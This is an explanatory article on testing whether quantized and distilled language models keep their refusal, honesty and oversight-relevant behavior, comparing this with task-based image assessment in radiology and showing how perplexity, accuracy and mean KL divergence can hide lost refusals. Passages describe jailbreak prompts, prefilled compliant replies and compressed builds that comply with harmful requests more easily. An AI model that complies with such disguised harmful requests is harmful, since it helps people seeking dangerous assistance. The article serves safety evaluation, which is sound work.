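# Testing whether quantized and distilled language models keep their safety behavior

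## How models are compressed and which behavior has to survive

Model compression means making a smaller copy of a trained neural network that behaves nearly the same but needs fewer computing resources to run. The two main methods for language models are quantization and distillation. Quantization uses fewer bits to store each of the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary hardware, includes a quantization tool called *quantize*. According to the tool's documentation, quantizing the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to a common 4-bit format shrinks it from 32.1 GB to 4.9 GB.

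The file that users run is often not the model the developer evaluated. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, writes that chat models on phones and laptops are mostly 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command and usually checked only for general ability. Qwen's guide *llama.cpp* takes users through the conversion and describes only one check, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of reference text (lower is better). The guide also mentions that some conversions do not work, and suggests that users who need one of those look for a copy from the community.

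The *original* is the full-precision model. A *build* is one compressed copy of it, defined by its compression method, bit width, settings and software. One original can have dozens of builds, and a safety result for the original does not automatically apply to any of them.

### Quantization

A quantizer divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and sets a scale for each group. The scale is the distance between neighboring values that the quantized model can represent. The quantizer divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores the whole numbers and the group's scale. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, for example −8 to 7. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the scale to get an approximate weight back. The rounding error is the restored weight minus the original.

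Take four weights and a scale of 0.1:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The errors depend on the scale, which quantizers calculate in different ways. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides the largest absolute weight in the group by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. Here that gives 0.70 / 8 = 0.0875. The first weight then becomes 0.35 instead of 0.3, and its error changes from −0.01 to +0.04. Two 4-bit builds of one model can therefore round the same weight in opposite directions.

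The effect of an error in a weight depends on the input that the weight multiplies. The −0.04 error in the third row changes the layer's output by −0.04 if the input is 1 and by −0.4 if the input is 10.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the variance of the quantization error, which is about Δ²/12 if the error is spread evenly over one step of width Δ. Each extra bit halves the step and so cuts the variance to roughly a quarter. Smaller groups also reduce the error, because an unusually large weight then enlarges the scale for fewer other weights, but they take more storage. Including scales and offsets, Kaya's 4-bit builds use 4.5 bits per weight in groups of 64 and 5 bits in groups of 32.

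The procedure in the table is **round-to-nearest**, the simplest way to choose the stored values. It works well at 8 bits but can do badly below that. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) tested it on OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters. Quantizing to 4 bits raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.34 to 10.54, worse than an unquantized model of the same family with less than a tenth of the parameters. At 3 bits the model was useless, with a perplexity of about 7,300.

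**GPTQ**, proposed by Frantar and colleagues, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to offset the rounding error, so that the layer's output on sample text stays close to the original. A weight can therefore end up at a value other than the nearest one. On OPT-175B, GPTQ gave a perplexity of 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

**AWQ** builds on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. When Lin and colleagues rounded a smaller OPT model to 3 bits, perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Leaving the 1% of weight channels with the largest inputs unrounded brought it back to 11.39, whereas choosing the channels with the largest weights barely helped (22.37). Since mixed precision is awkward for hardware, AWQ rounds all the weights, but first multiplies the important channels by a factor and divides their inputs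 by the same factor. This keeps the product the same, and a factor of 2 cuts the rounding error on those channels by about half. Too large a factor makes the rounding steps coarser for the other weights in the group, so AWQ uses sample text to search for a good compromise.

**GGUF**, llama.cpp's file format, supports several families of rounding schemes. The basic ones give each block of 32 weights its own scale, and sometimes an offset so the sixteen levels don't have to center on zero. The "K-quants" nest small blocks inside blocks of 256 and often compress the scales too. The "I-quants" replace small sets of weights, usually eight, with an index into a codebook of reference patterns. A name like Q4_K_M refers to a mix of precisions across the model, which is why the "4-bit" build of Llama 3.1 8B averages 4.89 bits per weight. According to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), nobody explicitly laid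 out the design decisions behind the K-quants, and Kurt finds that advice on which format to use is based mainly on anecdote and perplexity.

GPTQ and AWQ both need **calibration data**, sample text used to measure which inputs are large and which errors matter. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from randomly crawled websites (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lin and colleagues used a small sample of pre-training text. GGUF conversion doesn't require calibration data, but llama.cpp has a tool that computes an "importance matrix" from any text file the user supplies, which the quantizer can use to round the weights that matter for that text more accurately. None of these recipes requires harmful requests or refusals in the sample text. A calibrated model may still keep its refusals, but the rounding isn't designed to preserve them. Frantar and colleagues wrote in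 2022 that the effect of compression on measures other than accuracy, particularly bias, deserved thorough study.

### Distillation

A distilled student is a separate network with its own weights, usually far fewer than the teacher has, so it has no rounding error from quantization. What it learns depends on the training signal it gets from the teacher.

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of how far one such distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution P and a student distribution Q it is

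KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · log( P(c) / Q(c) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens c. Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions match. It is also not symmetric: with the student's distribution in first place, the same numbers give about 0.10. Quantizers' documentation uses the same quantity as a check on quality, with the original in the teacher's place.

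In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities at every position of a fixed set of texts, which amounts to minimizing this divergence. Because the probabilities contain more information than the text alone, the student in the example learns both that "Sorry" was the likely opening and how likely "Sure" was.

Often the developer has only the teacher's written replies and trains the student to reproduce them. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, from about 800,000 samples written by its large reasoning model R1. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that this process left out a safety training stage that R1 itself went through. That stage used a dedicated safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documents no such stage for the students, so any refusal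 behavior they have came from R1's replies or from the models they started as.

Both approaches train the student on text it didn't generate, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a worst case from imitation learning theory, in which the effect of a small error grows with the square of the sequence length. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate replies and the teacher score them token by token. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tested this on small translation, summarization and arithmetic models, and the students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with the older methods. Those gains were in task quality. Whether refusal also carries over better presumably depends on whether the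 training prompts include requests the model should refuse.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied the direction of the divergence. Putting the teacher's distribution first penalizes the student for assigning too little probability to any output that is plausible under the teacher's distribution, so a small student may spread its probability too thinly. Putting the student's distribution first penalizes the student for producing outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, and the student's replies become less varied. Neither direction performed best on every task.

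### The behavior at stake

Three kinds of behavior matter for safety here.

**Refusal** is declining a request. If the original model declines to explain how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards, the compressed model should decline too. It should also keep answering harmless requests that merely sound alarming. A test has to count refusals of harmless requests, called over-refusal, separately because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts.

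**Honesty** is stating what is true even when the prompt invites something else. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) gave quantized models simple statements, such as that New York is the capital of the United States, and asked whether each was true or false. Some prompts told the model to be honest, others to be neutral or to lie. The answers stayed fairly stable under the honest and neutral prompts, but the deceptive prompts could change correct answers to incorrect ones. A model that lies when told to is partly just following instructions, so isolating the effect of compression requires comparing the quantized model's results with the original's under the same prompt.

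The third kind is **behavior that oversight relies on**, meaning whatever a supervisor uses to see what a model is doing or to keep it within bounds, such as faithful explanations. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chain of thought a reasoning model writes before answering influences whether it refuses. One distilled model almost always complied when the chain opened with the model trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, but it refused in all 15 continuations when the opening said that someone was asking how to do it. Reading the reasoning can therefore warn a supervisor that the model is about to comply. If compression broke this link, the supervisor would lose that warning, and the refusal rate might not change.

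Internal signals also have to survive compression if a monitor is to use them. Fu and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, and these could still distinguish true statements from false ones when the quantized model misjudged them. A model that acts through software tools also has to stay within its permissions. For example, an assistant that may only read a calendar should not begin sending e-mail after quantization.

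### What a fidelity test needs

A fidelity test compares a build with its original on one of these behaviors, and it has five parts. The reference is the model whose behavior is the standard. For a quantized build this is the original, while for a student it could be the teacher or the model the student started from. The task is the exact decision being tested, and the cases are the prompts that call for it. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each reply. A decision rule, set in advance, defines how large a difference is acceptable.

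Kaya's study of three small chat models has a reference, a task, test cases, a judge and a decision rule. The reference is each model at 16 bits. In one task, the model receives jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past refusal. Kaya used 400 prompts held out from development. A larger language model reads the request and the full reply and judges whether the reply does what the prompt asked. A compressed build counts as equivalent to the original if the 90% interval for the difference between their rates of compliance lies entirely within 5 percentage points of zero.

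On that task the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than its original, far outside the margin. Kaya also ran 562 plainly harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place, to see whether the model would continue it. The same build passed that test, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. But when Kaya labeled a sample of those replies by hand, the interval was −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to show equivalence. Whether this build counts as faithful therefore depends on the task, who labeled the replies, and how many were labeled.

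## How radiology moved from pixel error to reader performance

Radiology had a similar problem with processed images. Computed tomography (CT) scans expose patients to X-rays, and nuclear medicine scans expose them to radioactive tracers. Hospitals would like to use lower doses, but lower doses produce noisier images. Denoising software can make these images look much more like full-dose ones, but radiologists may still find tumors less reliably in them. The usual measures of image similarity turned out to be poor predictors of how well radiologists can find tumors.

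### Pixel error and structural similarity

The simplest of these measures is root mean squared error (RMSE). For a processed image X and a reference image Y, each with N pixels, it is

RMSE = √[ (1/N) · Σ (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² ],

where the sum runs over all the pixels. Lower is better. Many papers convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), 20 · log₁₀(largest possible pixel value / RMSE). This is in decibels and goes up as the error goes down.

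Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images' average brightness, contrast and pattern, which brings it closer to how people see. In the form that *Dose Reduction in Scintigraphic Imaging Through Enhanced Convolutional Autoencoder-Based Denoising* gives, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_X μ_Y + C₁)(2σ_XY + C₂)] / [(μ_X² + μ_Y² + C₁)(σ_X² + σ_Y² + C₂)].

Here μ is an image's mean, σ² is its variance, and σ_XY is the covariance of the two images. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Software usually calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

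Both measures average over the whole image, and a lesion may take up very little of it. For example, suppose a reference image of 100 by 100 pixels is flat except for a lesion of 3 by 3 pixels that is 10 units brighter than its surroundings. The scanner adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, so the RMSE is 10. A filter then reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 4 but erases the lesion. The average squared error is 4² = 16 at the 9,991 pixels outside the lesion and 16 + 10² = 116 at the nine lesion pixels. The average over the image is 16.09, so the RMSE is about 4.01, compared with 4.00 if the filter had kept the lesion.

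SSIM has the same weakness. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, this image has 8,836 windows, and only 81 of them touch the lesion. In the others the reference is flat, so σ_Y and σ_XY are zero and the variance part of the formula reduces to C₂ / (σ_X² + C₂), which rises as the noise falls. Smoothing therefore improves the score in more than 99% of the windows, whatever it does to the lesion.

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a brain MRI scan with a simulated lesion added. MRI scanners can work faster by collecting less data. At four times the normal speed, the lesion was visible whether a conventional method or a neural network reconstructed the image. At eight times, neither reconstruction showed it. Yet the network's image at eight times the normal speed had a lower RMSE than the conventional image at four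 times, which did show the lesion.

### Image quality as performance on a task

The alternative is to define an image's quality by how well someone can use it to do a particular job. Harrison Barrett developed this approach in a series of papers, *Objective Assessment of Image Quality*, that began in 1990. Kyle Myers co-wrote the second, in 1995, and the two later wrote a textbook, *Foundations of Image Science* (2004).

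A task-based assessment has four parts. The task is a specific decision, such as whether a liver scan shows a metastasis. The population is the set of cases, some with the disease and some without. The observer is the person or algorithm that makes the decision, and the figure of merit is a number that measures how well the observer performs. The same image can be good enough for one task or observer but not for another.

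Suppose a reader rates each image from 1 (certainly no lesion) to 5 (certainly a lesion). A cutoff turns the ratings into decisions. The hit rate is the share of images with a lesion that the reader calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without one that the reader calls positive. With 100 images of each kind, the results might look like this:

| Ratings that count as "lesion" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
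|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

A looser cutoff finds more lesions but raises more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) is the most common figure of merit. As Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.84. Because only the ranking matters, the AUC doesn't depend on where the reader sets the cutoff, so two readers with the same AUC can miss very different numbers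 of lesions.

Human readers are slow and don't always agree with themselves, so researchers often use a model observer, an algorithm that gives each image a score. The best possible one is the ideal observer. It compares how probable the image would be with a lesion and without one, which requires complete knowledge of the images' statistics. The Hotelling observer is more practical. It takes a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the weights that best separate the two kinds of image, and needs only averages and covariances. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

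SNR² = Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the average image with a lesion and the average image without one, and K is the covariance matrix, which describes how pixel values vary from image to image. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUC is Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the example above, the noise is independent across pixels with a variance of 100, and Δ is 10 at nine pixels and zero elsewhere. SNR² is then 9 · 10²/100 = 9, so the SNR is 3 and the AUC is about 0.98. The filter reduces the RMSE by 60%, but it also erases the lesion, so Δ becomes zero and the AUC falls to 0.5, which is chance. A gentler filter might cut the noise's standard deviation from 10 to 4 and the lesion's contrast from 10 to 3. If the noise stayed independent, the SNR would fall to 2.25, because the filter weakened the lesion more than the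 noise.

No filter can improve the ideal observer's performance, since processing an image can't add information about the patient. But filtering can help a limited observer, such as a human, by putting the information into a more usable form. So a denoiser could help radiologists, but finding out whether it does requires a test on the task. To imitate human readers, researchers often use a channelized Hotelling observer. It passes the image through a few filters, called channels, that pick out coarser or finer detail roughly as human vision does, and then applies the Hotelling formula to their outputs.

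### Cleaner images without better detection

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising*, tested denoising networks of different depths on simulated images with a signal at a known position. A 3-layer network reduced the RMSE from 75.4 to 13.1 and raised the SSIM from 0.37 to 0.94, and a 13-layer network reached 11.5 and 0.95. But the Hotelling observer detected the signal less well in the denoised images than in the noisy ones, and deeper networks made its performance worse. The loss was largest for small signals. The networks were trained to minimize squared error, which counts every pixel equally, so a small signal had little effect on training. Denoising did help when the observer was a shallow neural network, too limited to make full use of the noisy images.

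Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, ran a more realistic test on heart scans. In these scans, healthy heart muscle takes up a radioactive tracer, and areas with poor blood flow take up less and appear as defects. They simulated 4,800 patients with varied anatomy, half of them with one of four kinds of defect, and simulated scans at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of it. For each kind of defect and each reduced dose, they trained a network to predict the normal-dose image, again by minimizing squared error. They then used a channelized Hotelling observer to detect the defects. Earlier studies had found that this observer performs much like human readers on the same task.

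Denoising significantly improved RMSE and SSIM at every dose and for every kind of defect, but it did not significantly change the AUC for any of them. The paper's abstract describes detection as often degraded. That description fits the observer's SNR, which fell for all four kinds of defect, better than it fits the AUCs. The network removed a real defect in some sample images and created a false one in others.

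The Hotelling formula shows why the cleaner images didn't help. Denoising reduced the variation that K describes, which alone would have raised the SNR. But it also shrank Δ, the average difference between images of hearts with and without a defect, enough to lower the SNR overall.

In *DEMIST* (2024), Rahman, Yu and colleagues from the same group added a second term to the network's training objective, which penalizes errors in the observer's channel outputs at the location of the defect. They evaluated the method on clinical scans from 338 patients, with artificial defects inserted. This time the AUC was significantly higher than for the low-dose images, and also higher than with an ordinary denoiser. Fidelity improved too. The fault in the earlier network therefore seems to lie in its training objective rather than in denoising itself. GPTQ and AWQ are closer to the ordinary denoiser,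 because their calibration text need not contain any refusals.

*Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer* (2024), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared eight CT denoisers, five of them neural networks. On a patient's scans at a quarter of the normal dose, six of the eight raised PSNR by 2.4 to 3.8 decibels, and the best raised SSIM from 0.83 to 0.94. To test detection, Kc and Zeng simulated scans of a phantom, a standard test object, with four faint disks between 3 and 10 mm across. They gave a model observer 200 image regions with each disk and 500 without. On average, it detected the disks about equally well in denoised and untreated quarter-dose images, and better in normal-dose images. The phantom's background was uniform, so this study alone can't show whether the same would happen with real anatomy.

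Studies with human readers have had similar results. Delfino and colleagues describe one by Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in which three radiologists gave reduced-dose liver scans with deep-learning reconstruction a higher average quality score than standard-dose scans with conventional reconstruction (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). But they detected only 136 of the 161 lesions in the reduced-dose scans, and 159 in the standard-dose scans. Since both the dose and the reconstruction method changed, the study can't show which caused the drop in detection.

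In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times in one session, at the standard dose and at about 54% and 36% of it. They reconstructed every scan with both deep learning and iterative reconstruction, an established method. Two radiologists marked lesions without knowing the dose or the method. A third, who could use all of the patient's earlier and later scans, decided which lesions were real. The researchers analyzed 348 lesions of up to 20 mm and counted a lesion as found if at least one reader marked it with enough confidence.

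| Dose | Reconstruction | Noise in the liver (Hounsfield units) | Lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Iterative | 11.2 | 83.0% |
| Standard | Deep learning | 7.0 | 83.0% |
| Medium | Iterative | 13.5 | 63.8% |
| Medium | Deep learning | 8.1 | 65.2% |
| Low | Iterative | 15.4 | 57.8% |
| Low | Deep learning | 8.8 | 58.9% |

At each dose, deep learning removed a lot of noise but did not significantly change detection. The low-dose images with deep learning had less noise than the standard-dose images with iterative reconstruction, but readers found 84 fewer lesions in the low-dose images. Of those 84, 80 were no larger than 10 mm. Njølstad and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the lower dose, though the extra scans were taken slightly later, when the liver was a little less bright, which may have contributed.

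For lesions above 10 mm, detection fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%, which was not statistically significant. The low dose might therefore be acceptable for following large lesions but a bad choice for finding small metastases. A single image quality score would not show that difference.

### The cost of reader studies

The main objection to task-based assessment is the work involved. A reader study needs experts, suitable images and a trustworthy reference, and its result may not carry over to other scanner settings, software versions or tasks. Delfino and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every possible use of a general-purpose device this way. Many imaging devices enter the US market for general use based on physical tests and overall impressions of quality, usually without data on specific clinical tasks.

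Radiology's move to reader performance is thus incomplete, though it has gone further in professional guidance. According to *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends using task-based measures to evaluate how well CT systems show low-contrast detail.

Model observers and simulated trials avoid much of the cost of testing with human readers and patients. A model observer is an algorithm that can score thousands of images and gives the same answer each time. In a simulated trial, the researchers know exactly which patients have a defect, and nobody receives any radiation. *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT* reports a study that applied a model observer across several centers. Early virtual studies now typically use such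 algorithms in place of human readers, according to *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography*. Yu and colleagues recommend using simulated trials to choose which methods deserve a clinical study, not to replace that study. A model observer is a good substitute for human readers only on tasks where researchers have compared the two.

These tests still depend on the chosen task, so an observer that looks for a known defect in a known place can't detect a false structure somewhere else. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, where hallucinations are structures that a neural network has wrongly added to an image or removed from it. These are hard to predict, so a test designed around one kind of lesion can miss them. Their method compares small patches of the restored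 image with the reference at different levels of detail and flags those that differ too much for experts to inspect. This again measures similarity, but within each patch, so accurate pixels elsewhere in the image can't hide a local error.

### The language model as reader

One way to apply this to compressed language models is to treat the model as the radiologist and the prompts as the cases. A harmful request corresponds to a scan with a lesion, and a refusal corresponds to reporting a lesion. Refusing a harmful request is then a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm.

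Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, score 13 models this way and draw their ROC curves, although they take the method from signal detection theory rather than radiology. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same theory to a model's decision whether to act, counting a hit when the model acts and should. When testing a build, this scoring can show whether it has lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or has become less willing to refuse in general.

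In the imaging studies, software changed the images, whereas quantization changes the reader, which here is the model. Testing a quantized model is therefore more like checking whether a radiologist still reads scans as well after a night without sleep than like evaluating a denoiser. It is also much cheaper than a reader study because a build can answer thousands of prompts quickly, though a person or a program still has to label the answers.

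The comparison with radiology fails when adversaries write the prompts. Tumors don't adapt to evade a particular radiologist, so if the patients in a study resemble those a hospital will see, the hit rate reasonably predicts the share of tumors its radiologists will find. But people seeking harmful help can reword a request until it works. An original and its build may have the same hit rate, each refusing 990 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, yet wordings that succeed may be much easier to find for the build, and an attacker needs only one. Anyone who can download the build can also search it for weaknesses that the original never had. Including jailbreak prompts, as Kaya did, makes the test harder, but a fixed set covers only the attacks in it.

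### The judge as reader

Alternatively, the replies can be compared to scans and the judges to radiologists. The original model's reply to a prompt corresponds to the full-dose scan, and the quantized or distilled model's reply to the processed one. Quantization or distillation then changes what the judges read, as image-processing software changes what radiologists see.

Comparing replies by their similarity can miss a dangerous change. If a build drops the word "not" from a 200-word warning about mixing cleaning products, the other 199 words still match. A similarity score would barely change, but a judge asked whether the advice is dangerous should catch the error. Fluency can also be misleading. Delfino and colleagues point out that the conventional eightfold brain scan was visibly poor, which would have made a radiologist cautious, whereas the network's version looked good enough for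 a diagnosis. Similarly, users can tell that something is wrong when a build writes gibberish, but not when a faulty build writes smoothly.

The comparison with radiology is also limited here because quantization can change whether a reply is harmful, while processing a scan can hide a tumor or create a false one in the image without changing the patient's disease. A fidelity test therefore has to estimate how many of the build's replies are harmful, and judges' mistakes distort that estimate. Using several judges, as radiology uses several readers, shows how much the result depends on who labeled the replies.

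Adding judges doesn't make up for the lack of an independent test of whether a reply is harmful. When radiologists disagree about a suspected tumor, a tissue sample can often settle the matter. Njølstad and colleagues didn't have one for every lesion, but their third radiologist could use scans that the two readers had not seen. When judges disagree about a reply, there is often no further evidence to consult. They can run malicious code to see whether it works, but well-informed people draw the line in different places on whether a general explanation of how thieves use stolen credit cards is harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a small Llama model label each reply three times and sent unresolved disagreements to a panel of further judges. This makes the labels more consistent, but judges who share a blind spot will agree on the wrong label.

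## Why average scores and divergence measures can miss a safety change

People who compress language models usually check the result with perplexity, benchmark accuracy or the average KL divergence from the original. Each of these is an average over many tokens or questions, so it can show little difference even when the compressed model's refusals have changed.

**Perplexity** is calculated from the probability a model gives to each actual next token in a reference text. It equals e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, so a model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1/6 would have a perplexity of 6. According to *Perplexity*, a page of llama.cpp's documentation, the project's contributors normally measure it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. AMD's *Perplexity Evaluations* describes the same test for the company's quantization tool.

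**Accuracy** is the share of benchmark questions the model answers correctly. Two common benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier quantization studies. All ten reported conventional performance measures such as accuracy or perplexity, but only one also evaluated behavior.

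**Mean KL divergence** is the build's KL divergence from the original, averaged over all positions in a text. The documentation of llama.cpp gives these results for Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2:

| Version | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Positions where the most likely token differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 6.23 | – | – |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 6.23 | 0.001 | 2.3% |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6.25 | 0.005 | 4.0% |
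| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6.41 | 0.031 | 8.1% |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 9.75 | 0.445 | 28.9% |

The 4-bit build's perplexity is only 2.8% higher than the original's, but its most likely next token differs from the original's at about one position in twelve. The probability of the correct token fell by 98.7 percentage points at one position and rose by 95.1 at another.

### Losses and gains that cancel out

The drop in a model's accuracy equals the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. The drop can be tiny even if both shares are large.

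*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, on the same 1,000 GSM8K problems. Averaged over five samples of calibration text, the GPTQ copy scored 74.28% and the AWQ copy 73.70%, a difference of only 0.58 points. Yet the two copies differed on whether they got the answer right for 17.66% of the problems. Going from GPTQ to AWQ, 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. Gains and losses tend to cancel more completely between two compressed copies than between a compressed copy and the original, and people compare compressed copies when they choose which one to use.

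*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of evaluating compressed language models by counting **flips**, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes from one wrong answer to another are not counted. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, while flips reached 13.6%.

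Losses and gains nearly balance even though a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer that changes may become another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Answers with a small gap change most easily, and wrong answers tend to have smaller gaps. On MMLU, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's right answers but 13.2% of its wrong ones.

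Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Then 30 right answers become wrong, and 53 wrong answers change. If a third to a half of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 to 26 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, although about 50 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Rababah and colleagues calculate how much two models with equal scores can disagree. If both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both answer correctly can range from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. Two models that each score 60% may therefore be right on exactly the same questions, or they may both be right on only 20% of all questions, with exactly one of them right on the other 80% (the churn).

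Singh collected published question-by-question results for 1,707 pairs, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 pairs both models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

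Newer quantized models in the survey change less, but their accuracy scores miss just as large a share of the change. Median churn was 13.7% for community-made copies of models from around 2023 and 4.8% for one vendor's copies of Llama 3.1. In both groups, median churn was about 5.2 times the median change in accuracy. The survey covers only results that people chose to publish, so these figures may not hold for quantization in general.

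Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If a model gives two correct tokens a probability of 0.5 each, its perplexity on them is 2. A build that gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 1 also has a perplexity of 2. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changed the log-probabilities of tokens in Wikipedia text roughly as symmetric noise would, and symmetric noise does not change their average.

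A refusal rate is an average too. If a build stops refusing 20 of 500 harmful requests and starts refusing 20 others, its rate stays the same. The change could still be serious if the first 20 are for help with explosives and the others are for insults. A tester therefore has to look at which replies changed as well as how many.

Some churn is expected even from a very faithful build. Kaya found that 8-bit builds changed the judge's label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts without significantly changing the rate of harmful replies. Churn therefore needs a baseline. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) uses the number of decisions that change when the same model restarts. Both 8-bit builds in that paper changed more decisions than a restart did, so restarts alone don't account for the churn.

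### One decisive token among hundreds

KL divergence is never negative, so a change at one position can't cancel out a change at another. But averaging across positions can still dilute a large change at an important one.

Suppose a tester compares two models on a 400-token reply to a harmful request. For the first token, the original gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the build gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence there is about 2.0. If it is 0.01 at each of the other 399 tokens, the mean is

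(2.0 + 399 · 0.01) / 400 ≈ 0.015.

That is half the mean divergence of the 4-bit Llama build in the table, yet this build would usually start by complying. The first token matters this much because refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, as Kaya notes from earlier research.

The choice of test text can make the change even harder to detect. WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles, which rarely, if ever, require a model to decide whether to refuse, so the test may not include any token that depends on that decision. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found a similar problem when testing whether small quantized models could still define rare words. Perplexity depends mostly on common tokens, and models with the same perplexity signal differed twelvefold in how much of this ability they had lost.

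Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured refusals directly in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They quantized the key-value cache but not the weights. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. This figure doesn't count requests that the model refused only after quantization, so the net fall in its refusal rate may be smaller.

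Llama 3.1's perplexity rose to 31.0 with a 3-bit cache, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost its refusals at 6 bits, and its perplexity rose more than a thousandfold. A refusal warning based on perplexity would have been correct only for Qwen. It would have missed the change in Mistral and raised a false alarm for Llama.

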